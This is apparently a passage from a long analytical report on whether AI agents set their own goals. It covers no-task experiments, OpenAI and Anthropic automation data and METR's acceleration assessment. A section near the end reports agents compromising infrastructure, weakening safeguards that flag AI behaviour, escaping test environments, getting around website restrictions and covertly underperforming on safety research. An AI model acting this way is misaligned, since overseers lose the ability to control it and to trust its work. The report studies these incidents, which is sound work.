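The data on messy work allow a rougher estimate. If agents' horizon on messy work stays a fixed fraction of their horizon on benchmarks, it reaches each benchmark level after a constant delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues' data up to early 2025 fit this pattern, since agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. If the pattern still holds, in about 18 months agents will handle messy versions of tasks that they can now handle only in tidy form.

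Naam's comparison suggests that it no longer holds. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew from June to October 2026, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. On that evidence, AI is getting better at the work people give it, but more slowly than at tidy tasks, so the gap between the two is widening. But the data cover only four months at one company, and users may have given the agents harder jobs as the models improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

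## Experiments that give a model no task

Almost every test described so far gave the model a goal, even if only a vague one. To find out whether a model sets its own goals, researchers have to withhold the goal. This is difficult because a language model needs a prompt before it produces anything, and the prompt usually hints at what to do.

### Projects, self-study and philosophy

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six commercial models in a loop with a lasting memory:

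1. The agent receives a prompt that includes the words "You have no external task and can do what you want".
2. It reasons, and it can save or reread notes or send a message to the person running the experiment. It can't run code.
3. Its final answer becomes a private note to itself, which starts the next cycle.

Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

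- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. OpenAI's o3 read up on how ants find routes by scent, proposed adding a repellent scent to algorithms based on ants, and wrote a program to test the idea. It then found four bugs by working through the program in its head.
- In four runs, the agent studied its own methods. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next cycle by sending a message. It reread its notes instead, and then designed a new experiment that predicted only the general kind of action.
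- In seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 started with the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and ended with whether its existence had meaning because it was finite.

GPT-5 and o3 each chose projects in all three of their runs, and Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three, while Grok 4 showed each of the three patterns once. If runs fell into the patterns at random, in the same overall proportions, at least three of the six models would show a single pattern in all their runs only about 3% of the time. These tendencies therefore probably reflect differences between the models rather than chance, although the categories came from the same 18 runs.

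The experiment provides less evidence about whether a model would start anything unprompted, because the prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. An agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. The operator's replies also had an influence. After the operator told Gemini that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free, Gemini chose emergence as its first topic.

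Two copies of a model talking to each other get even less direction. In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes 200 such conversations for each of several models, all starting from some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Some pairs invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns, then either tried to end the conversation or repeated themselves. In 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations, the copies ended up in a coherent but repetitive discussion of why they couldn't stop. Anthropic calls this a "lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". The copies had nothing to work on except the conversation, which made a lasting project unlikely.

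The most common topics changed quickly from one model to the next. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. If another round of training can replace a model's usual topic, that topic is better described as a by-product of training than as something the model was pursuing.

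### Familiar tasks, repeated

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent from Qwen3-4B, a small model, and told it to be curious. On each run it had to invent a task, solve it by writing and running code, and save a summary for the next run. It solved its own tasks very well, but they were standard exercises for beginning programmers: writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter and several programs for checking square numbers. The model's training text must have contained many such exercises.

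The agent also sometimes set itself the same task again because it hadn't recorded that the task was finished, or had recorded the result without the task. It looked at the files around it only when the prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Feedback from a person improved its next choice, but the agent didn't save the feedback, so the improvement soon disappeared. Better record-keeping reduced the repetition, which suggests that some of it came from poor memory rather than an inability to think of new tasks.

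Larger models also tend to repeat their choices. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) gave coding agents an empty computer and told them to decide for themselves what to do. Each time they started on a clean machine, Claude built the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns grow and die on a grid, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list, though the programming language sometimes changed. After 42 rounds of additions, both programs had become too tangled to maintain.

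These were one researcher's informal tests, and they don't show why a model returns to the same theme every time. It might have a goal, or it might just have a most likely answer to the question "what should I build?", as most people do when asked to name a colour. To tell these apart, a tester would have to check whether the model still steers towards the Game of Life when that conflicts with something else, such as a user's request for a spreadsheet. Ou did not test this, but found that the direction was easy to change. When the prompt suggested spending 80% of the effort on improving existing work and 20% on exploring, Claude stopped adding shallow features and progressed to more advanced mathematics of the same kind.

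### Agents that read the files and left them alone

In the largest of these experiments, *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents invented working files from four public services: a city choosing which residents' proposals to fund, a hospital planning its ward staffing, a college assembling its course catalogue and a local authority monitoring its waterways. Each set contained unfinished work worth doing, such as a review awaiting a decision, a gap in the records, or an unfair shortfall that shows up only when someone compares two files. The researchers knew how each item should be resolved, and the team concerned had the authority to resolve it.

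The files changed only when the agent changed them. In a real office, a new file or a colleague's reply might prompt an agent to act, and nobody could tell whether it had acted on its own initiative. Ten models each had up to 50 turns per run, with 15 runs for every combination of files and prompt, or 2,400 runs in all. Three of the four prompts set no task: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files.

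Without a task, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. They spent more than a quarter of their turns rereading files. With the explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half, so many of them summarised files they had not opened. The unfinished business made little difference. In an earlier experiment with the same models and almost no files, agents without a task produced something in 16.0% of runs, and the difference from 18.7% could be chance.

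Most of the ten models were small or old by late 2026. Four had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4, probably the most capable, was 18 months old. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Sonnet 4 wrote a file with checkable content in about half of its runs without a task. Apertus-8B, a small Swiss model, had the highest production rate, at 90%, but most of what it wrote was filler. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, produced something in only 1.7% of runs.

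The researchers later added 600 runs with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." This is much closer to what a manager might say, and it sets a loose task. Nine of the models behaved almost as they had with no task, working on a pending decision in only 3.1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in these runs, did so in 87%. The table compares how its runs ended with how the original no-task runs ended.

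| How the run ended | Ten models, no task | Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to see what needed doing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing and ran out of turns or time | 80.3% | 10.0% |
| Read the files, wrote nothing and stopped | 2.7% | 0% |
| Wrote only filler | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Wrote checkable content with no errors | 9.3% | 46.7% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% | 35.0% |

Sonnet 4.5 was far more active, but 21 of the 49 runs in which it wrote checkable content contained a claim that contradicted the records, such as a wrong budget figure. The other nine models wrote checkable content in only 30 of their 540 runs under this prompt, and none of it was wrong. Sonnet 4.5 may have attempted harder things, but a manager would still have to check every figure in its reports, whereas an agent that does nothing leaves the records unchanged.

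The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 the city's files with no task, only the prompt "Do what you want." It wrote checkable content in 13 of 15 runs, and six of those 13 contained contradictions. Sonnet 4 had written checkable content in 12 of 15 runs, with two contradictions, but these are too few runs to show that the newer model was less accurate. Sonnet 4.5 also ran through Anthropic's own software for coding agents, which may have made it more likely to act. Still, these runs are a reason to doubt that the 18.7% average applies to language models in general.

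### Newer models that choose their own goals

AI Village, a project that keeps a group of agents running with their own computers and a shared chat, regularly lets them choose what to do. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a week in which they made generative art, news digests and a program that fetched pictures from NASA. AI Digest (2025) reports that two months later they first spent their time documenting supposed computer bugs, which were mostly their own mistakes, and then built tools for managing their memory.

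By February 2026 the group included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a week in which the agents' biggest joint projects were about themselves. They built an archive, a handbook and a searchable timeline of 487 events from the Village's 325 days. Several agents coordinated on the timeline by researching different periods at once and dividing up the numbering to avoid clashes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than 50 essays, largely about how agents work together. But agents also reported publishing work that had never reached the website. An AI system wrote the account of the week, so it may contain errors too.

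The agents still had some direction from the organiser, who urged them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village eventually needed an automatic reminder for idle agents. Other agents kept elaborating a plan until it collapsed. Kozobarich suggests that both problems occur because an agent with an open-ended goal has no reliable way to tell when it has finished.

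In the longest experiment, Masumori, Doi and colleagues in Japan (*OpenLife*, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A timer woke each agent regularly, and each time the agent's notes about who it was and how it should act went back into its prompt. The agents had no assigned task, but computing cost money, and an agent that used up its budget would stop running.

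The designers had thus given the agents the goal of survival, and the agents were bad at pursuing it. None earned enough to keep going on its initial $600, so the researchers began paying each a basic income of $15 a day. No agent earned any money until day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of one agent's essays. The agents failed partly because opening an account online usually requires a phone number or proof of being human. But Masumori and colleagues also conclude that models are competent at solving the problems they are given and markedly weaker at finding the problems that would help them survive.

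Some of what the agents did served no obvious purpose. One, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music, while another, sami, mostly wrote. Both ran on the same model, Sonnet 4.6, so the difference can't be a fixed habit of the model like the Game of Life. Uro's composing is probably the closest thing in these experiments to a goal that an agent took up and kept. It falls short because nobody tested whether uro would keep composing if it had to give something up to do so, or if someone asked for other work. A difference in the two agents' starting notes, or in what people said to them, could also have led them to start different activities, and each agent's own notes would then have kept it doing the same thing.

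None of these experiments used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which are much better at assigned work than the models tested. It is unknown whether they are also better at choosing their own work.

### Carrying on after the task has gone

An agent can also keep working without a goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through a job. They kept the history of earlier actions, and the prompt explicitly allowed the agent to ask for clarification. The jobs were set in simulations of a household, a science laboratory and an online shop. The table shows how often two of the five models acted anyway.

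| Model | Household | Laboratory | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |

In the household setting, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the next step was obvious, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted in 28.9%. In some responses, it wrote that it had been given no task but acted anyway.

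The agent was probably continuing a familiar sequence. Liu and colleagues found signs of how this habit develops when they trained smaller models to imitate records of completed jobs. As training went on, the models gave less attention to the task description and more to what was in front of them. They also became more likely to repeat the recorded action when the researchers substituted a task for which it was wrong. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

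This helps explain why agents without a task can be idle in one experiment and busy in another. The public-service files contained problems but no half-finished sequence of actions, so an agent had to decide where to begin. The household agents were already partway through a sequence of actions. Acting without instructions is therefore poor evidence of self-direction, and people should be cautious about inferring intentions when an agent does something unrequested in real use.

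### Systems built to invent their own tasks

Some researchers build a system that chooses goals, instead of waiting for a model to choose one. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, picks tasks for another program to practise. An older approach, similar to the cup-stacking robot's, favours tasks on which the learner's success rate is changing. But a simulated world can contain endless trivial variations, such as moving a chair to slightly different places, and a learner can keep improving at those forever. OMNI therefore also uses a language model to predict which available tasks people would find interesting, given what the learner can already do.

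The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system by some of the same researchers, rewrites itself. It keeps a collection of coding agents, starting with one, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent from the collection, favouring those with high scores and those that have produced few descendants.
2. Have a language model read the records of the agent's attempts and propose an improvement.
3. Have the agent make the change to its own code.
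4. Test the new version on programming problems, and keep it if it still works.

The system raised its score on a benchmark of real software faults from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods. Keeping weaker agents in the collection helped, because some of the best agents descended from ones that had scored poorly.

The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) is closer to ordinary office software. According to the paper, it starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes and chooses its own tasks overnight from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement. A preset policy rules out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

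| System | What it chooses | Who set the standard of interest | Who set the standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI | The next task to practise | A language model imitating human taste, as the designers instructed | The designers of the simulated worlds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changes to its own code | Nobody: it looks for whatever raises the score | The researchers, by picking the benchmark |
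| *GenericAgent* | Maintenance jobs while the user is away | The developers, through the built-in routines | The developers, through the same routines |

In each case people decided what the system should value, as Lenat did for AM. OMNI is more flexible than AM because its language model has learned from opinions on nearly every subject, so it should still be able to judge what is interesting when the subject changes. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor, also has a language model write the code for new simulated worlds and for checking success. People specify very little of the detail, but they still told the system to look for tasks that are learnable and interesting. All of these systems invent subgoals that serve a final goal they did not choose.

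### Unable to choose, or trained to wait?

Developers train commercial models to follow instructions, and some of the software around them further discourages independent action. The standard prompt in the software on which OpenLife was built includes the sentence "You have no independent goals" and an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or power. By default, the agent also stays silent when it has nothing to do. Masumori and colleagues removed all of these restrictions in late April, and activity that no message had prompted rose steeply. They also began telling the agents that they were artificial life and merged their separate conversations into one record, so the removal may not explain the whole increase. Still, idleness can clearly come from the instructions as well as from the model.

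The public-service agents also behaved as if they were waiting for instructions. In 32.4% of the runs without a task, the agent stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% when there were almost no files. The software gave it no way to ask for one, so Kozachek and Srivastava recorded these runs as inaction. GPT-4.1-mini, which stated this most often, was also among the models that most often mentioned the pending decisions and least often worked on them. The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. On the college's files, one small model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another, although all three prompts meant the same thing.

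However, noticing that a decision is needed is easier than making it, and the explicit task in that experiment was only to write a summary. The researchers did not also tell the same models to settle the pending reviews, which would have shown whether the idle ones could. Some of the idleness may therefore reflect a lack of skill.

Training to wait for instructions can't explain the failures in experiments where the prompt told models not to wait. Nachkov's agent was told to invent tasks and kept inventing the same ones. The OpenLife agents were active for weeks without finding a way to pay for themselves. The Village agents were free to choose their goals and spent much of their week cataloguing their own past. Prompting gets a model started quite easily, but so far it has done much less to make the model choose well or build on its earlier choices.

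Nachkov and colleagues think this is because nobody has trained models to generate tasks, and they see no reason why such training should fail. That is plausible, given how much training has improved models at solving problems, but they have not tried it. The training would need a way to score the choice of a goal, and whether a goal was worth choosing cannot be checked automatically. Developers could use people's ratings or, as OMNI does, a model that imitates them. A system trained this way might become very good at finding problems that its developers consider worthwhile. That would make it a more useful analyst, but it would not show that the system had any goals of its own.

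## What is seen when such systems are put to work

Agents in real use are nearly always given a task, unlike the agents in those experiments. The most detailed records of their work come from AI research, which suits the question because it involves both routine analysis, such as checking whether a training run is going wrong, and choosing what to study. AI companies also have the strongest models, staff who know how to use them and a commercial reason to automate as much work as they can.

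### Which parts of research OpenAI hands over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on 6 September, sorts the text that coding agents produced for the company's researchers by the kind of work it served. The categories come from Epoch AI and fall into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
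3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and tests, and operate the hardware that serves models to users.
5. Analyse experiments, models, their use after release, and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

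Planning would take up little of the text even if agents made every decision, because a decision to study one thing and not another may fit in a sentence, while the code to test it can run to thousands of lines. The small share for planning is therefore weak evidence about who decides. OpenAI's own account is more informative. The company says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as still calling humans "central to AI development" in November.

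The changes of direction OpenAI describes fit this account. In July, people at the company paused part of its training for two weeks after a security incident. From January to September, contributions to safety and alignment research rose by 77%, the largest absolute rise of any area OpenAI tracked. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the company attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the July incident. Agents may have done much of the extra work, but the explanation for the shift toward safety research involves only people.

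OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition without choosing a subject, or even handling a vague one. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision to advance AI and methods of keeping it safe. Researchers ordinarily have to find good questions as well as answer them, so this goal seems to require open-ended work. It does not require self-direction, because OpenAI would still decide the purpose of the research.

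### How often agents finish a job without help

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November. It estimates how often agents completed an assignment with no human intervention, grouping assignments by how long a person would need. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

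Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of assignments to write code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring is close to routine analysis, since the agent watches known measurements for known kinds of trouble. Code for serving models has to fit a large existing system and run fast on expensive hardware. The low success rate on this task, which isn't especially open-ended, shows that some well-specified work is still hard for agents.

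The trend is harder to interpret because researchers decide what to delegate. Suppose agents did only these two kinds of work, and their ability at each stayed the same. If monitoring made up a fifth of the assignments, the overall success rate would be 36%. If researchers learned what agents were good at and raised monitoring to two fifths, the rate would rise to 47%. Researchers who come to trust their agents may also hand over harder problems, and then the success rate understates the improvement. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

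However, a change in the mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If researchers had assigned only serving code in March, the overall success rate would have been 25%, slightly above the actual 23%. The comparison is rough because the rates for the two kinds of work cover assignments of various lengths, but it suggests that the agents improved.

A more serious problem for the present question is that OpenAI's September report left out assignments whose outcome was uncertain, as classified by an AI agent. A researcher who asks an agent to repair a crashing program can soon see whether it still crashes, but if she asks which of three ideas deserves a month's work, nobody may know for a year whether the answer was good. The scoring method therefore favours bounded tasks, and the success rates provide little evidence about judgement tasks.

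The September report also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Intervening could mean granting a trivial permission, supplying a fact the agent had no way to know, or warning that the whole approach was wrong. A person who gave such a warning may have supplied most of the judgement in a few words. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish these cases, although for open-ended work the kind of intervention matters more than the number.

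Anthropic's results are more favourable to the idea that agents can handle vague requests. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% half a year earlier. But in each case people wanted a particular piece of software, and someone could usually tell whether the result worked. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task that can't be judged by whether a program works, its staff found none of the designs useful.

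### Busy agents and finished research

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that the figure may sound like three additional researchers for each human one.

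The comparison uses agents' running time, and an hour of that can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's work. An agent may finish a job that would take a person three hours in ten minutes, or spend all night on a mistaken idea. Four agents may try the same repair at once, and the researcher may keep only one result. The human workdays in the comparison aren't all spent on experiments either, because OpenAI counts the organisation's managers and infrastructure staff as researchers.

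Spending has grown even faster than running time had grown by August. The median researcher's agents used over $600 of computing a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and $2,400 a day in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, which raises spending whether or not more research gets done.

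OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If a team with 60% of its people and all of its agents does as much as the full team would without agents, each remaining person is about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain for a technology that most of the researchers used only modestly at the start of the year, but far below the fourfold gain one might infer from adding 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and people may overrate a tool they enjoy or underrate colleagues whose work they seldom see.

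Counts of code are no better as a measure of research. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2025, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Experiments are closer to what a research organisation wants. OpenAI's September report found that the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025, but warned that available computing power had also grown a lot.

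The November data are less encouraging. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's charts as showing that researchers' use of agents had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code had also risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence that agents speed up research much less than their activity suggests. Experiments may instead have been limited by computing power, which more agents can't supply, or researchers may be running better experiments rather than more of them. Charts of totals don't show which experiments were worth running, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

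The clearest sign that agents have replaced some human work at OpenAI comes from technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts to a main internal technical support channel have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that has picked up the questions. Agents have taken over this whole kind of work, but the person asking for help already knows what she wants fixed.

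### An outside assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's figures mostly describe activity and individual tasks, while METR tried to measure the pace of progress. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

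METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

- Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
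- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less closely fitted to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the added speed, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The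 two judgements sound different mainly because METR's headline figure compares the present with the past, whereas Anthropic compared the present with what it would be without AI.

The 80% is the least secure of these numbers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to have been the reason. That change came when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning was introduced. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and METR's larger figure is for the period since then.

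Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential material. METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that would help other developers go faster. That is a sensible commercial reason, but readers still have to take the central judgement largely on trust.

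Some readers have used the assessment to ask whether Anthropic has reached the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in its own safety policy. Progress meets that threshold when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI's work is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

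Neither the threshold nor the assessment measures who chooses the research. A laboratory could easily double its pace if people picked every question and agents tested the answers overnight. As Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so faster improvement on the index does not necessarily mean equally fast improvement on open-ended work.

One finding in the assessment does bear on open-endedness. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But OpenAI, in its September report, expects that as automation proceeds, the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace. If the ability to choose good questions were scarce and AI lacked it, such a limit should begin to appear. METR may not have seen one because agents are beginning to help choose the questions. It could equally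 be because a few hundred experienced researchers already have more good ideas than they have had time to test, in which case faster testing will help for a while regardless of who comes up with the ideas.

### How much freedom users allow

People outside the laboratories are also letting agents do more without approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally needs the user's approval before it takes certain steps. According to measurements published by Anthropic, new users let it proceed without these approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions or more did so in over 40%.

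Anthropic's own staff show a similar trend. In the part of the study that The Greek Courier (2026) reprints, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Since results improved, carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the drop in interventions. However, Anthropic's engineers are unusually skilled at directing Claude, and they may have learned to write requests that need less correction.

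The same study compares what people allow with what models can do. Claude Code stopped within about 42 minutes in 99.9% of turns, while METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from that period, was nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

The two numbers aren't comparable, though, because a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person. An agent that does a five-hour job in half an hour would count as 30 minutes in Anthropic's figure. Real users also interrupt, change their minds and ask for small things, whereas METR gives an agent one long task. So the figures are compatible with an overhang but can't show how large it is.

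These measurements cover less than the word "autonomy" suggests. A programmer who turns off approvals stops checking each command, but she has already said what the program should do, so she has given the agent more discretion only over how to do it. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 later sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, to find out whether people without formal training in programming can direct an agent through complex technical work. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so they are usually there to tell it what to do next. To measure an agent's discretion over goals directly, companies could use the records they already keep to count how often it proposed a project that nobody had asked for and how often its user accepted.

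### Unrequested actions

Agents in use have also done things that nobody wanted. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down its model-training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that another group of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed the incident. According to EconoTimes, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments.

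Whether such an action shows a goal of the agent's own depends on what the action was for. If a monitor keeps stopping an agent's program and the agent switches it off so that the program can finish, the agent is using a bad means to reach its assigned goal. It would suggest a goal of the agent's own if the agent weakened monitors wherever it found them, including those that didn't affect its work, and kept doing so even when this slowed its work. A list of incidents can't distinguish these cases, because it records the damage but seldom the alternatives the agent passed up. A count of 80 also doesn't give a rate without the number of runs in which nothing happened.

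In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Claude appears to have used a method nobody requested to complete its assignment. The restriction blocked something it needed for that assignment, and it would otherwise have had no reason to get around it. One would expect this kind of persistence from training that rewards finished tasks, and it can do harm on a real website whatever the agent's goal.

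In November, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research than on comparable work with a different stated purpose, and that the drop went along with the model's ethical doubts. This finding is harder to classify because the explanation that fits Anthropic's cases, that the behavior was a means of getting the job done, doesn't explain doing the job badly. The model also acted against its users' requests, which is one mark of a goal that doesn't come from the current instructions.

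But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful work, and some safety research closely resembles it. For example, a researcher might teach a model to evade monitoring so that others can improve the monitor. A model trained to avoid harm might hold back on this research too, applying a standard its developers gave it to a case they would have decided differently. The secrecy makes this worse for the people relying on the results, but it does not show where the standard came from.

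Holding back is also much less than choosing a goal, because the model avoids some assignments without picking anything to do instead. The finding would be stronger evidence of self-direction if the model also steered other projects towards some result of its own, or if it kept holding back after the researchers had explained the purpose of the work and answered its objections. If it returned to full effort after the explanation, that would suggest it had misjudged the request.

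Companies are more likely to notice harmful initiative than harmless initiative, because they monitor for security breaches and broken rules. An agent that added a useful but unrequested chart to every sales report would trigger no alert, and its user might assume that someone had asked for it. Incident reports are therefore a poor guide to how often agents pursue something unrequested, and an even poorer guide to whether they would keep pursuing it when it interfered with their assigned work.

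## Forecasts and surveys, and how earlier ones turned out

Records of agents at work cover only the present. Many people have also forecast what AI will do next, giving dates or probabilities, and enough of those dates have passed to show how such forecasts tend to go wrong.

### Simon's forecasts

In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. In 1985, the leading commercial AI programs were still expert systems. No machine can do every human job today, so his forecast was off by at least four decades.

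His narrower forecasts did better. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later. The theorem is harder to date. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996, but its importance is debatable. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved 68 years after the forecast, is indisputably important.

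So Simon and Newell were right that computers would do both things but badly underestimated how long it would take. The 1965 forecast has a further problem, because neither achievement enabled a computer to do any other job. Still, a missed date is weak evidence that something will never happen, and a forecast in 1968 that computers would never win at chess would have been worse than Simon's.

### The line between routine and non-routine work

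The best-known forecast on the cautious side came from economists. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Many other tasks are easy for people, but nobody can write down the rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had put this as "We can know more than we can tell". The economists' table of examples, lightly reworded, looks like this:

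| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and dealing with people | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace many workers. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual work | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace many workers. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers have little effect. |

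A simple model of production explains why computers would help the people in the top right-hand box:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · (L_N)^β

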